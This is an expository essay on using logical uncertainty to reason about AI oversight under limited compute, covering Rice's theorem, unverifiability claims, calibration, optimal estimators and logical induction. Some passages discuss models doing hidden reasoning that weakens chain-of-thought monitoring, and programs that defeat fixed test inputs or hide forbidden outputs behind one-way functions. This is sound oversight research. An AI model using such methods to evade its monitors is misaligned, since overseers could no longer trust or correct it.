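# Reasoning under logical uncertainty as a basis for AI oversight with limited computing power

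## The question an overseer faces when it cannot finish the computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Someone who knows how to multiply but has not yet multiplied 7,919 by 6,841 is logically uncertain about the product. The idea comes from the philosophy of probability and from mathematical logic, where people have long asked how strongly to believe an unproved conjecture. It matters for AI because a trained model is a program made up of a very large set of fixed numbers (its weights) and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output.

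The overseer is the person or system that must judge a program's behaviour and decide whether it may run. It may have all of the program's code and weights and still not know what the program will do, because finding out would take more than its compute budget, the amount of calculation it can do before it has to decide. Reading a program shows what each step does, but often the only known way to find out where a billion steps lead is to run them. For example, a programmer can understand every line of a one-page program that computes the digits of pi without being able to name the millionth digit.

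Overseers of AI systems have had a partial way around this problem. Language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is much easier to follow than the weights. Developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would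 take a strong student about 40 minutes; earlier models had got no further than 6-minute problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts that this trend will continue as models scale.

Reasoning that a model does not write down still takes place in its calculations, and an overseer with the weights can inspect every number in them. So the less reasoning the model writes down, the more the overseer has to rely on what it can conclude from the program itself.

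### Two ways of not knowing an output

Suppose a computer has one input wire and one output wire, and you know exactly which algorithm it runs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this set-up to separate two reasons for being unsure of the output. You have empirical uncertainty if you don't know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you did not see. Thinking can't resolve this, so somebody has to look at the coin. You have logical uncertainty if you know the input but have not worked out what the algorithm does with it, for example when it computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. You can resolve this kind of uncertainty by thinking.

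A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi in about a second. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the digit in position 10^100, which nobody can compute. Most people would give each of its ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. This seems sensible, although nothing about the digit is random and nobody had proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits of pi are evenly distributed.

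Ordinary probability theory does not allow that 1/10. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. So φ must also have probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. The theory allows no value in between, for this digit or for the one in position 10^100. Garrabrant and colleagues give this argument and trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

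This happens because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner sees every consequence of what it knows. The assumption is harmless in many uses, because the consequences are easy to work out and the uncertainty that matters is about the world. But an overseer already has the code, which determines everything it wants to know. Its uncertainty is about consequences of the code that are hard to work out, and it would have no such uncertainty if it were logically omniscient.

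### A program with a 40-bit input

Suppose an overseer monitors a program that takes a string of forty 0s and 1s as input and always halts. On some inputs, the program may give an output the overseer has forbidden, such as a command to open a valve that must stay shut. The overseer has the complete source code but only enough computing power for one million runs. There are 2^40 possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, so it can test fewer than one in a million of them. If a million runs took an hour, trying every input would take about 125 years.

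Question A asks whether the program ever gives the forbidden output. Question B asks on what fraction of inputs it does so. Write K for the number of inputs that produce the forbidden output. Question A is then whether K is greater than zero. The answer to question B is the failure rate, which is K/2^40 if every input is equally likely. (Under some other stated distribution of inputs, the failure rate is the total probability of the K bad ones.)

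K is as definite as the number of primes below a thousand. It was fixed when the program was written, and nothing the overseer thinks or does will change it. The overseer can, however, change its credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in a particular claim about K. People easily confuse K with this credence because both are numbers between 0 and 1 and both are called "the probability of failure".

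The overseer's credence that the program can fail may be very different from the failure rate it expects. Suppose the overseer has read the code and considers K equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its credence that the program can fail is 0.5, but the failure rate it expects is half of 1/2^40, or about 4.5 × 10^-13. If it has instead established that the program fails on one input in a thousand, its credence that the program can fail is 1 and the failure rate is 0.001.

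Two overseers can expect the same failure rate and still have reason to make different decisions. Suppose one knows that a program's failure rate is 0.001, while the other is 99.9% sure that the program never fails and gives a 0.1% chance that it fails on every input. Both should assign a probability of 0.001 to failure on the next random input. But over a thousand random inputs, the first has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure and is unlikely to see more than a few, while the second has a 0.1% chance of seeing a thousand. The second could also resolve its uncertainty with a single run, from which the first would learn almost nothing.

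The probability of trouble on the next input combines logical and empirical uncertainty. The overseer calculates it by multiplying its credence that K = k by k/2^40 for each possible value k, then adding up the results. If it knew exactly which inputs were bad, its only uncertainty would be empirical, about which input will arrive. If it knew instead that the next input would be forty zeros, it could remove the remaining logical uncertainty with one run.

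### Unprovable, undecidable and over budget

Mathematicians use "undecided" and its relatives for several situations, and arguments about whether anyone can oversee AI often run them together.

Whether a sentence is unprovable depends on the formal system. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the proof in an appendix. The proof constructs a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, contradicting itself. If it proved the negation of G, it would prove that a nonexistent proof exists, which a slightly stronger assumption than consistency rules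 out. A stronger system may settle G, but it will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

Undecidability, by contrast, is a property of an infinite family of questions. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such an algorithm existed, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

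Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check. The proof shows how a test for behaviour could be used to decide halting. For any program X and input w, we can write a new program that first runs X on w and, if that run ends, gives a forbidden output. The new program can give the forbidden output exactly when X halts on w, so an infallible test for forbidden outputs would solve the halting problem.

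Neither theorem shows that a yes-or-no question about a single program is undecidable. Either the algorithm "print yes" or the algorithm "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

Neither obstacle applies to the 40-bit program. A loop over all the inputs decides question A, and a record of that loop is a proof of the answer, though an extremely long one. But the loop takes more computation than the overseer has available.

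Most questions in oversight become decidable with a time limit. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever gives a forbidden output, on inputs of any length and however long it runs. But checking whether a program does so within T steps on inputs of at most n bits always finishes, because there are fewer than 2^(n+1) inputs to try, each for at most T steps. Most deployed systems already have such limits, since services cap the length of a request and cut off runs that take too long. Finite memory has a similar effect. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory and no new input must stop or return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, and if it returns, it repeats the same loop forever.

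Limiting the input length and running time helps less than it may seem to. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases, and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces has 10^5000 possible prompts of a thousand pieces. The time limit also changes the question from whether a program ever misbehaves to whether it misbehaves within T steps. A program can behave perfectly for T steps and do something dreadful on the next one, and it is hard to choose T for a system that keeps rewriting itself indefinitely.

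Ordinary probability theory allows doubt about unprovable sentences. As Yuan explains, a coherent set of probabilities that accepts the axioms of arithmetic is a probability distribution over the mathematical structures that satisfy those axioms. These structures agree on everything provable and differ only on sentences the axioms leave open. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure about Gödel's G, but it must be certain about the 40-bit program, which is what an overseer is actually unsure about.

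### What the unverifiability theorems assume

Gumbau Mezquita's paper is the broadest recent statement of the view that nobody can verify the alignment of a general AI system. Its theorems mostly restate classical results, so the definitions matter. An "alignment property" is any non-trivial set of partial computable functions, which are functions that a program can compute, possibly with no answer on some inputs. A "universal alignment verifier" must accept any program and decide, without ever making a mistake or abstaining, whether the function that program computes belongs to the set. The inputs are all the natural numbers. Under these definitions, it follows directly from Rice's theorem that no such verifier can exist.

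Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI built only from machines guaranteed to halt would escape undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. If the structures represent possible hardware configurations, then no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita grants in the same corollary, however, that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed finite system, such as the 40-bit program. Melo and colleagues are therefore right that the question is decidable for the program's overseer, but a million runs are far too few for an exhaustive search.

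Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even a fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. This is closer to the overseer's difficulty. The paper also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential check. This conclusion is too strong, because the assumption would rule out polynomial-time methods but not methods whose running time grows faster than any polynomial and slower than an exponential.

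A further theorem concerns self-modification under a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the result depends only on what the program computes, and the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then (given a technical condition about programs that never answer) no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to the property "this modification preserves the status", is valid. But it does not support Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can be given lasting certification.

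A small counterexample shows that an undecidable family can contain many programs whose safety is easy to determine. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input and never outputs 2. Let each modification swap the outputs 0 and 1 and turn any other output into 2. This rule meets the theorem's conditions; for instance, it would make a program that always outputs 5 unsafe. But a program that starts by printing 0 on every input will print 1 on every input after one modification, then 0 after the next, and so on forever. Although the program never stops changing, anyone who reads the rule can see that it stays safe.

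The paper's result about practical monitoring has a similar gap. It covers schemes that test a program on a finite set of inputs, fixed by a known rule, and approve any program that behaves well on them. A program can defeat such a scheme by behaving well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. But the result does not cover schemes that read the program's code, where the list of special inputs would be visible, or schemes that pick inputs at random after the program is finished. A few random runs would be enough to catch a program that misbehaves on almost all inputs.

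So the theorems rule out a verifier that is always right and never abstains, for all programs at once, but they allow one that proves what it can and otherwise admits that it does not know. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints 0 has a one-line proof of safety, despite Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular deployed system ever falls into the gap is an empirical question about that system. Still, "I don't know" is of little use to someone who must decide soon, and the theorems do not establish what an overseer should believe in the meantime.

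### Credence and calibration

A proof search with a limited computing budget either finds a proof or does not. Levine (2026) points out in the survey *Math for AI Safety* that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a more graded answer before any proof is available. One proposal for providing such answers is logical induction, which sets credences much as a market sets prices.

Mathematicians already hold graded beliefs of this sort, and some are quite exact. Yuan's example is a large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisibility. By the prime number theorem, a reasonable credence that N is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. If the last digit turns out to be even, the credence drops to zero, and if it is odd, the credence doubles to about 1 in 115. This change comes from a very small calculation, without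 any new observation of the world, and a long enough calculation would bring the credence to 0 or 1.

N is either prime or not, so a credence of 1 in 230 is usually judged by calibration, the agreement of credences with frequencies. About 30% of the claims to which a reasoner gives 30% should be true. If 80% of them are, as Garrabrant and colleagues remark, the reasoner is not particularly reliable. The credence of 1 in 230 meets this standard because roughly one in 230 of the untested numbers of about N's size is prime. Calibration is a property of a collection of judgements, so a single credence about one program can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

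Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose 100 programs out of 1,000 can give a forbidden output, and an overseer assigns each program a 10% probability of being able to do so. The overseer is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose between the programs. A useful overseer would assign 1% to some programs and 90% to others, and about 1% of the first group and 90% of the second would be able to give the forbidden output.

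To check its calibration, the overseer needs claims whose answers eventually become known. Its compute budget is too small to answer question A for the 40-bit program by brute force, but it can practise on smaller programs. A program with a 10-bit input has 1,024 possible inputs, so a million runs would settle question A for 976 such programs, and the overseer could compare the answers with the credences it had written down beforehand. It would then have to assume that its record carries over to larger programs. That is a strong assumption for rare failures, because a 10-bit program that fails at all fails on at least one input in 1,024, while the 40-bit program can fail on a single input in 1.1 trillion. Practice on the small programs will never include a failure that rare.

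## Consistency rules for credences about code

An overseer can check its credences against one another even when it can't yet check them against the truth. If it is 90% sure that a program is safe and 30% sure that the same program is unsafe, it has made a mistake that it can find without running the program.

*Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states probability theory's three basic rules for sentences. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. A reasoner with limited computing power can easily obey the first rule, but to obey the other two reliably, it would have to recognise every logical truth and every pair of incompatible sentences.

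### Betting on a distant digit of pi

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a practical problem with his own theory of personal probability, which he had based on choices between bets. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. To comply, the overseer of the 40-bit program would have to compute for 125 years before placing a one-pound bet on question A.

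The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that the difficulty is general and not specific to pi. Like Good in 1950, he proposed weakening the rules so that a reasoner has to respect only the implications it has noticed.

Suppose the overseer has credence 0.9 that a counter in the program never passes 7, and 0.6 that the program never opens the valve. It then traces the code and sees that the valve can open only if the counter passes 7. Its credence in the valve claim must now be at least as high as its credence in the counter claim. It could raise its credence in the valve claim to 0.9, lower its credence in the counter claim to 0.6, or set both to a value in between, and the consistency rules don't determine which.

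Until the overseer notices that the counter claim implies the valve claim, an opponent can guarantee that it loses money. The overseer's credence in a claim is the price it considers fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. An opponent who has already traced the code could sell the overseer a counter ticket for 90p and buy a valve ticket from it for 60p. Whenever the counter ticket pays out, so does the valve ticket, so the opponent keeps at least 30p whatever the program does. The weakened rules permit these credences, though logical induction is stricter and limits what an efficient opponent can win over time. The weakened rules also don't help the overseer choose a credence for the valve claim before it has traced the code, when it most needs one.

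### Credences in every sentence

In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman instead asked what a reasoner without limits should believe. Gaifman's coherent probabilities cover every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about infinitely many cases. According to Yuan, they amount to a probability distribution over mathematical structures. Gaifman also required the credence that a claim holds for every number to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that it holds for the first n numbers. Without this requirement, a reasoner could be certain of each case and also certain that some case fails.

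Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, combined Gaifman's condition with a principle they trace to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot: a reasoner should not give probability zero to something possible, because no evidence can raise a credence of zero. The strongest form of the principle contradicts Gaifman's condition, but they proved that some probabilities satisfy both the condition and a weaker form of the principle.

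Such a reasoner can learn general laws from examples. Let U be the claim that a program passes on every input, of any length, and let S(n) be the claim that it passes on the first n inputs. U implies S(n), so the credence in U after n passes is P(U)/P(S(n)). By Gaifman's condition, P(S(n)) falls towards P(U) as n grows, so the credence in U approaches 1 if P(U) is not zero.

An overseer's credence that a program is safe may approach 1 very slowly. Suppose the overseer considers K, the number of bad inputs to the 40-bit program, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every input equally likely to be the bad one if there is one. After a million inputs pass, its credence that the program is safe has risen from 0.5 to about 0.5000002.

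A worse problem is that no algorithm can compute the prior of Hutter and colleagues, or even approximate it by refining its answers forever. This follows from a theorem about two kinds of sentence that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013, whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014). A Π1 sentence makes a checkable claim about every number, such as "the program never gives a forbidden output at any step". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y", as in "for every input there is a step at which the program halts". Sawin and Demski showed that if a computable reasoner comes to believe every true Π1 sentence and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low credence in the limit to some true Π2 sentences.

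A self-referential sentence shows why. Suppose an algorithm assigns new credences every day, these credences converge to coherent limits, and its credence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1. Let G be the sentence "the algorithm's credence in G is below 0.01 on infinitely many days", which is Π2. If G were false, there would be a day after which the credence in G never fell below 0.01. The sentence stating this about that day would be a true Π1 sentence, so the algorithm's credence in it would approach 1. Since that sentence implies that G is false and the limits are coherent, the credence in G would approach 0 and so fall below 0.01, which is a contradiction. So G is true, and the limit of the algorithm's credence in it is at most 0.01.

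Once a reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic, Gaifman's condition requires a credence of 1 in every true sentence of either kind, including G, and no algorithm can meet that requirement. Computable approximations to other coherent priors exist. Demski proposed one in 2012, and a post titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that samples random programs instead of random sentences. By the theorem, each of these must lack either full belief in some true Π1 sentence or a decent credence in some true Π2 sentence. This hardly matters for the 40-bit program, because a finite calculation settles every question about its outputs, but it does matter for a program that runs indefinitely.

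### From the parts of a program to the whole

Consistency rules are more useful when an overseer has judged the parts of a program and wants a credence about the whole. Suppose the 40-bit program consists of an input checker and a valve controller, and never gives the forbidden output if both meet their specifications. The overseer is 90% sure that the checker meets its specification and 80% sure that the controller does. How sure should it be that both do?

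An overseer that is 90% sure the checker meets its specification and 80% sure the controller does can be at most 80% sure that both do. It must also be at least 70% sure of both, because its doubts about the two modules add up to 30% even if they never overlap. If the two claims are independent, its credence in both should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A shared library or author would tend to make the modules fail together, which pushes this credence towards 80%. The credence that the program is safe can be higher still, because a module may break its specification without opening the valve.

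With many parts, the gap between the bounds becomes very wide. If a program has 100 modules and the overseer is 99% sure that each is correct, its credence that all of them are correct can consistently be anything from 0 to 0.99. Assuming independence would make it about 0.37, but the consistency rules don't determine whether the overseer may assume that.

*Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (Logan, 2026) extends this reasoning to programs with branches and loops. Its system, PEDAL, builds on propositional dynamic logic, a language for statements such as "if A holds beforehand, B holds after every run of p that finishes". Each basic program behaves in some definite way, but the reasoner doesn't know which. Logan lists the ways the basic programs might change the machine's state and spreads the reasoner's credence over the list. The credence in a statement about a larger program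 is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the statement is true.

In Logan's main example, someone called Anne is 60% sure that program p always leads from A to B, and 60% sure that program q always leads from C to D. A third program, r, can run p when A holds and q when C holds. Anne wants to know whether r always ends in B or D. The axioms give a minimum credence of 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. To show that they give no higher minimum, Logan describes three possibilities: only p works as hoped, both do, or only q does. If their weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, then Anne's credence is 0.6 for p and 0.6 for q. But if A and C both hold at the start, r may run whichever program misbehaves, so it is reliable only in the middle case, with weight 0.2. (The paper prints the weights as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which would give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 instead.)

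Logan's conclusion that, without further information, Anne ought not to be more than 20% sure of r seems too strong. 20% is the lowest credence that fits her two judgements, but higher ones fit them too. If she has reason to think the two claims are independent, she should be at least 36% sure. It does follow that anyone who reports more than 20% should explain the basis for the extra confidence, which would be a good habit for people who sign off on software module by module.

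PEDAL also assumes logical omniscience. Anne may be unsure what p and q do, but she must give credence 1 to every theorem of the underlying logic, and so to every consequence of the way p and q fit together. This is a reasonable idealisation for someone who has only another programmer's description of p and q. It is less reasonable for an overseer with the source code, because what p and q do is itself a consequence of the code. One of PEDAL's rules has infinitely many premises: if a credence is at least r − 1/k for every large enough k, it is at least r. Logan expects that restricting credences to a finite set of fractions would make this rule unnecessary.

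Checking a list of credences for consistency is hard. Suppose the list assigns credences to sentences built from basic claims with "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether any probability distribution fits the whole list is called probabilistic satisfiability, and it is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, because a list on which every credence is 1 is consistent exactly when all its sentences can be true together. Unless P = NP, no method is fast on every list. Forty basic claims about a program have 2^40 combinations of truth values, which is also the number of possible inputs to the 40-bit program, so an overseer that checked the combinations one by one would be no better off than if it had tested the program on every input.

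### Consistent but absurd

Suppose a reasoner assigns a credence of 0.91 to the 10^100th digit of pi being 7, and 0.01 to each of the other nine possibilities. These credences sum to 1 and break no rule the reasoner could notice. An overseer could likewise be 99.9% sure that every program with an even number of lines is safe, and remain consistent until it found a counterexample.

Proofs may not gradually correct such credences, because the order in which a reasoner learns true theorems can move a coherent credence almost anywhere, according to the essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in each of two unproved claims, A and B, and considers them unrelated. It then sees a proof that A implies B. This rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 0.25. The case in which both are true has 0.25 of the remaining 0.75,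 so the credence in A drops to 1/3. A second proof of the same kind, with a new B, lowers it to 1/5, and a third to 1/9. Ten such proofs lower it to less than one in a thousand, even though they are all valid and A may well be true. The essay's full proof is more complicated because the reasoner won't always consider the claims unrelated, but the idea is the same. An overseer should worry about this if a program or its developer chooses which proofs the overseer sees.

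A later essay, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes a prior that resists this. The reasoner expects to learn sentences drawn at random, each with a fixed chance of being drawn next. While a sentence remains undecided, the credence in it can't fall below its chance of being drawn next or rise above one minus the chance of drawing its negation. This is an improvement, but the lower limit may be very low. If the chance of drawing a long statement about a program is one in a billion, an adversary who chooses which proofs the reasoner sees might still push the credence nearly that low.

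### The Benford test

So a limited reasoner also needs a standard of accuracy. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that if a statement belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, and the reasoner has no time to do better, its credence in the statement should be about 0.25.

The Benford test uses a series of powers of 3 that soon become too large to write out. The first that is too large is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But the first digit of 3^k is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log10(3) is less than log10(2), and over all the powers of 3 these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. So a fraction log10(2) of the powers of 3, or about 30.1%, begin with a 1, as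 Benford's law predicts. An algorithm passes the test if, within a set time limit, its credences that successive numbers in the series begin with a 1 approach log10(2).

One could pass by writing 0.301 into the code, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It rests on the notion of an irreducible pattern, an infinite class of provable or disprovable sentences that no fast program can usefully sort. Let W be any fast program that picks members of the class, K(W) its length in bits, and r the fraction of its first m picks that are provable. The class is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c and every such W and m ≥ 3,

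|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

Independent tosses of a coin with bias p would almost surely satisfy this bound. The sentences in the class have fixed truth values, but they look like coin tosses to a fast program. To pass the generalised test, an algorithm must assign credences that approach p along every irreducible pattern, without being told which patterns exist.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates how likely a sentence is to be provable from the record of similar sentences. For the Nth sentence in a list, it searches for a short program that places the sentence in a class, then counts how often earlier members of that class turned out to be provable. It favors a class that is simple and that no other short program can split into parts with different frequencies, much as an insurer chooses a risk group for a driver. An overseer could apply the idea to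 programs from a common source, giving a new program the failure rate of its class unless some quick test separated it from the rest.

The algorithm is impractical, as its inventors acknowledge. Its running time includes a factor of N^4, which is 10^24 for the millionth sentence. It isn't designed to be consistent, so it may give a sentence and its negation credences that don't add up to 1. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so the algorithm could be badly wrong about the first trillion sentences.

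### Estimates that no efficient correction improves

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) assigns credences only to questions that a known, finite calculation would settle, rather than to every sentence. The overseer's questions about the 40-bit program are of this kind. The paper's opening example is a car with the number plate 7614829. A friend who is no better than you at mental arithmetic offers you odds of 10 to 1 against the number being prime. As with Yuan's untested number, the prime number theorem gives a starting credence, here about 6%. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number raises the credence that it is prime to about 22%. That makes the bet a good one at 10 to 1, even though you would lose it, since the number is 271 × 28,099.

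To say what makes such a credence good, Kosoy and Appel judge a method by its average performance on questions drawn from a stated distribution. Let L(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A method P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time method Q,

average of (P(x) − L(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − L(x))² + ε(k),

where k measures the size of the questions and ε(k) is an allowance that becomes negligible as k grows. The squared error rewards a method for telling cases apart as well as for being calibrated. For the 1,000 programs of which 100 can fail, the flat credence of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09, while credences of 1% and 90% for the two groups bring it down to about 0.018.

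If P is optimal, no efficient program can compute a quantity that is correlated with P's errors. If one could, adding a suitable positive or negative multiple of that quantity to P's estimates would reduce the squared error, so P would not be optimal.

Kosoy and Appel recover much of ordinary probability from this definition. Under some technical conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated. The estimates for two incompatible answers add up to an estimate for "one or the other". When learning one answer doesn't help an efficient reasoner with another, the two estimates multiply to give an estimate for both, as 0.9 and 0.8 did for the two modules. Two optimal estimators for the same problem can differ only slightly on average, so the problem largely determines the right credence.

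The right credence may still be uninformative. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, published data can determine a hidden bit that no efficient method guesses noticeably better than a coin toss, so a constant estimate of 1/2 is optimal. Someone could write a larger version of the 40-bit program that gives its forbidden output only on the input that such a function maps to a published value, and only if the hidden bit of that input is 1. The overseer would have the whole source code, but the best credence it could compute within its limits on question A would be 0.5.

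Optimal estimators don't always exist, either. Kosoy and Appel prove that every problem has one if the allowance for error is looser and the estimator may consult a short string of advice that varies with the size of the question. But they do this by putting the best short program into the advice, and finding that program may take a lot of computation or be impossible. Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Their most practical result is for problems where one can efficiently generate sample questions along with roughly unbiased estimates of the answers. An estimator can then test all short programs on the samples and use the one with the smallest error, with no advice beyond what the generator needs. This resembles an overseer practising on small programs and has the same weakness. A low average error on a million ordinary programs is little evidence of accuracy on one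 that somebody wrote to deceive.

### Whether these numbers are probabilities

Philosophers disagree about what to call credences like these. On the strict view, a credence of 1/10 in a particular value for a digit of pi is incoherent. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes Jennifer Carr's defense of such ideal standards. Carr argues that if philosophers relax them to suit human limits, they have no principled way to say why a poor memory excuses an error and a bias doesn't. David Thorstad replies that philosophers can draw that line using the fixed features of a mind's architecture, and that it makes no sense to demand the impossible. Lopez-Wild adds that under the ideal standard, a careful planner and someone who reads tea leaves are both simply irrational.

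Lopez-Wild proposes requiring only what some computer program could do, given unlimited time and memory. This rules out some credences that other theories permit. For example, nobody can compute a "merely finitely additive" assignment, such as a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability 0 but one of them is certain to win. But the proposal does little to solve Savage's problem. A program with unlimited time can compute any digit of pi and try all 2^40 inputs, so the overseer would still fall short of the standard until it had done those computations.

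Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, accept the strict verdict that the credences are incoherent, but propose to measure how incoherent they are by the sure loss an opponent could inflict relative to the size of the bets. Suppose the digit is a 7. A reasoner with a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 3" will pay 10p for a £1 ticket that can't win, while one with a credence of 0.9 will pay 90p. Both are incoherent, but the second is much more so. A reasoner that computes more can reduce its rate of incoherence without ever reaching zero, which gives Savage a way to describe learning by thought alone. But an overseer can't always calculate its own rate. If its credence that the 40-bit program can fail is 0.3, its sure loss on a £1 ticket is 30p if the program is safe and 70p if it isn't, and it would have to answer question A to find out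 which.

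## How logical induction sets its probabilities

An overseer can't always calculate how much an opponent could win by betting against its credences, because that may depend on the very answers it lacks. But it can set a weaker requirement, that no opponent with modest computing power can keep winning forever. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues state this requirement precisely and describe an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm treats credences as prices in a simulated market, where small programs bet on errors in the prices.

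The condition applies over an unlimited number of days, so it requires an unlimited supply of questions, but the 40-bit program has only 2^40 inputs. Suppose instead that the overseer has a version of the program that accepts strings of any length, and that the overseer numbers the strings 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let R(n) be the sentence "the program's output on input n stays in range", where every output in the range leaves the valve shut. Suppose also that the program stays in range on every input, but that nobody has a proof covering all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves R(n), but the runs take longer as n grows.

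### Proofs, prices and worlds

The market gets its established facts from a deductive process, a computable procedure that produces a finite set of sentences each day, always including everything from the day before. The standard example produces, on day n, every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The overseer's deductive process could run the program on one input after another and add R(n) to the set once the run on input n has ended in range. The sentences don't have to be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues mention bits from a webcam image, so an overseer could in principle include its logs along with its proofs.

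A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and that price is the credence of the reasoner behind the market. A share in a sentence is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If R(5) has a price of 0.7 on day 3, the reasoner must buy or sell as many R(5) shares as anyone wants that day, at 70p each.

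The reasoner assigns explicit probabilities to sentences, which lets us distinguish what it already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to count before saying the same of a long sum of ones. In this framework, the reasoner doesn't believe the claim about the longer sum until it has explicitly assigned that claim a high probability.

The shares also need values before the proofs arrive. For this purpose, a world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, even if the assignment is contradictory. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" to every sentence the deductive process has produced by then and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". R(5) is true in some plausible worlds and false in others until the run on input 5 has finished, after which it is true in all of them.

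A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible. The definition allows this because a limited reasoner can't tell which worlds are impossible, and no algorithm could in general. But the reasoner can use a truth table to check any finite part of a world against the day's finite list of facts.

### Trades that change smoothly with the price

A trading strategy for day n is a list of sentences with the number of shares to buy of each. A negative number means a sale. The numbers are formulas that can depend on every price up to and including day n. In symbols, a strategy is

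T = x₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + x_k(φ_k − p_k),

where p₁ is the price of sentence φ₁ on day n, x₁ is the number of shares, and (φ₁ − p₁) stands for one share bought at that price. For example, buying three shares at 40p and selling two at 30p costs 60p. By the day's own prices, every trade is worth exactly nothing, because the cash spent equals the value of the shares. A trade is profitable only if the prices were wrong.

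The formulas can use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that is never less than 1. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the trade. This excludes the rule "buy one share if the price is below 80p", which jumps from one share to none at 80p. But a strategy can approximate that rule by buying a full share at 75p or less, nothing at 80p or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, such as two-fifths of a share at 78p. This is like giving the strategy prices with only finite precision.

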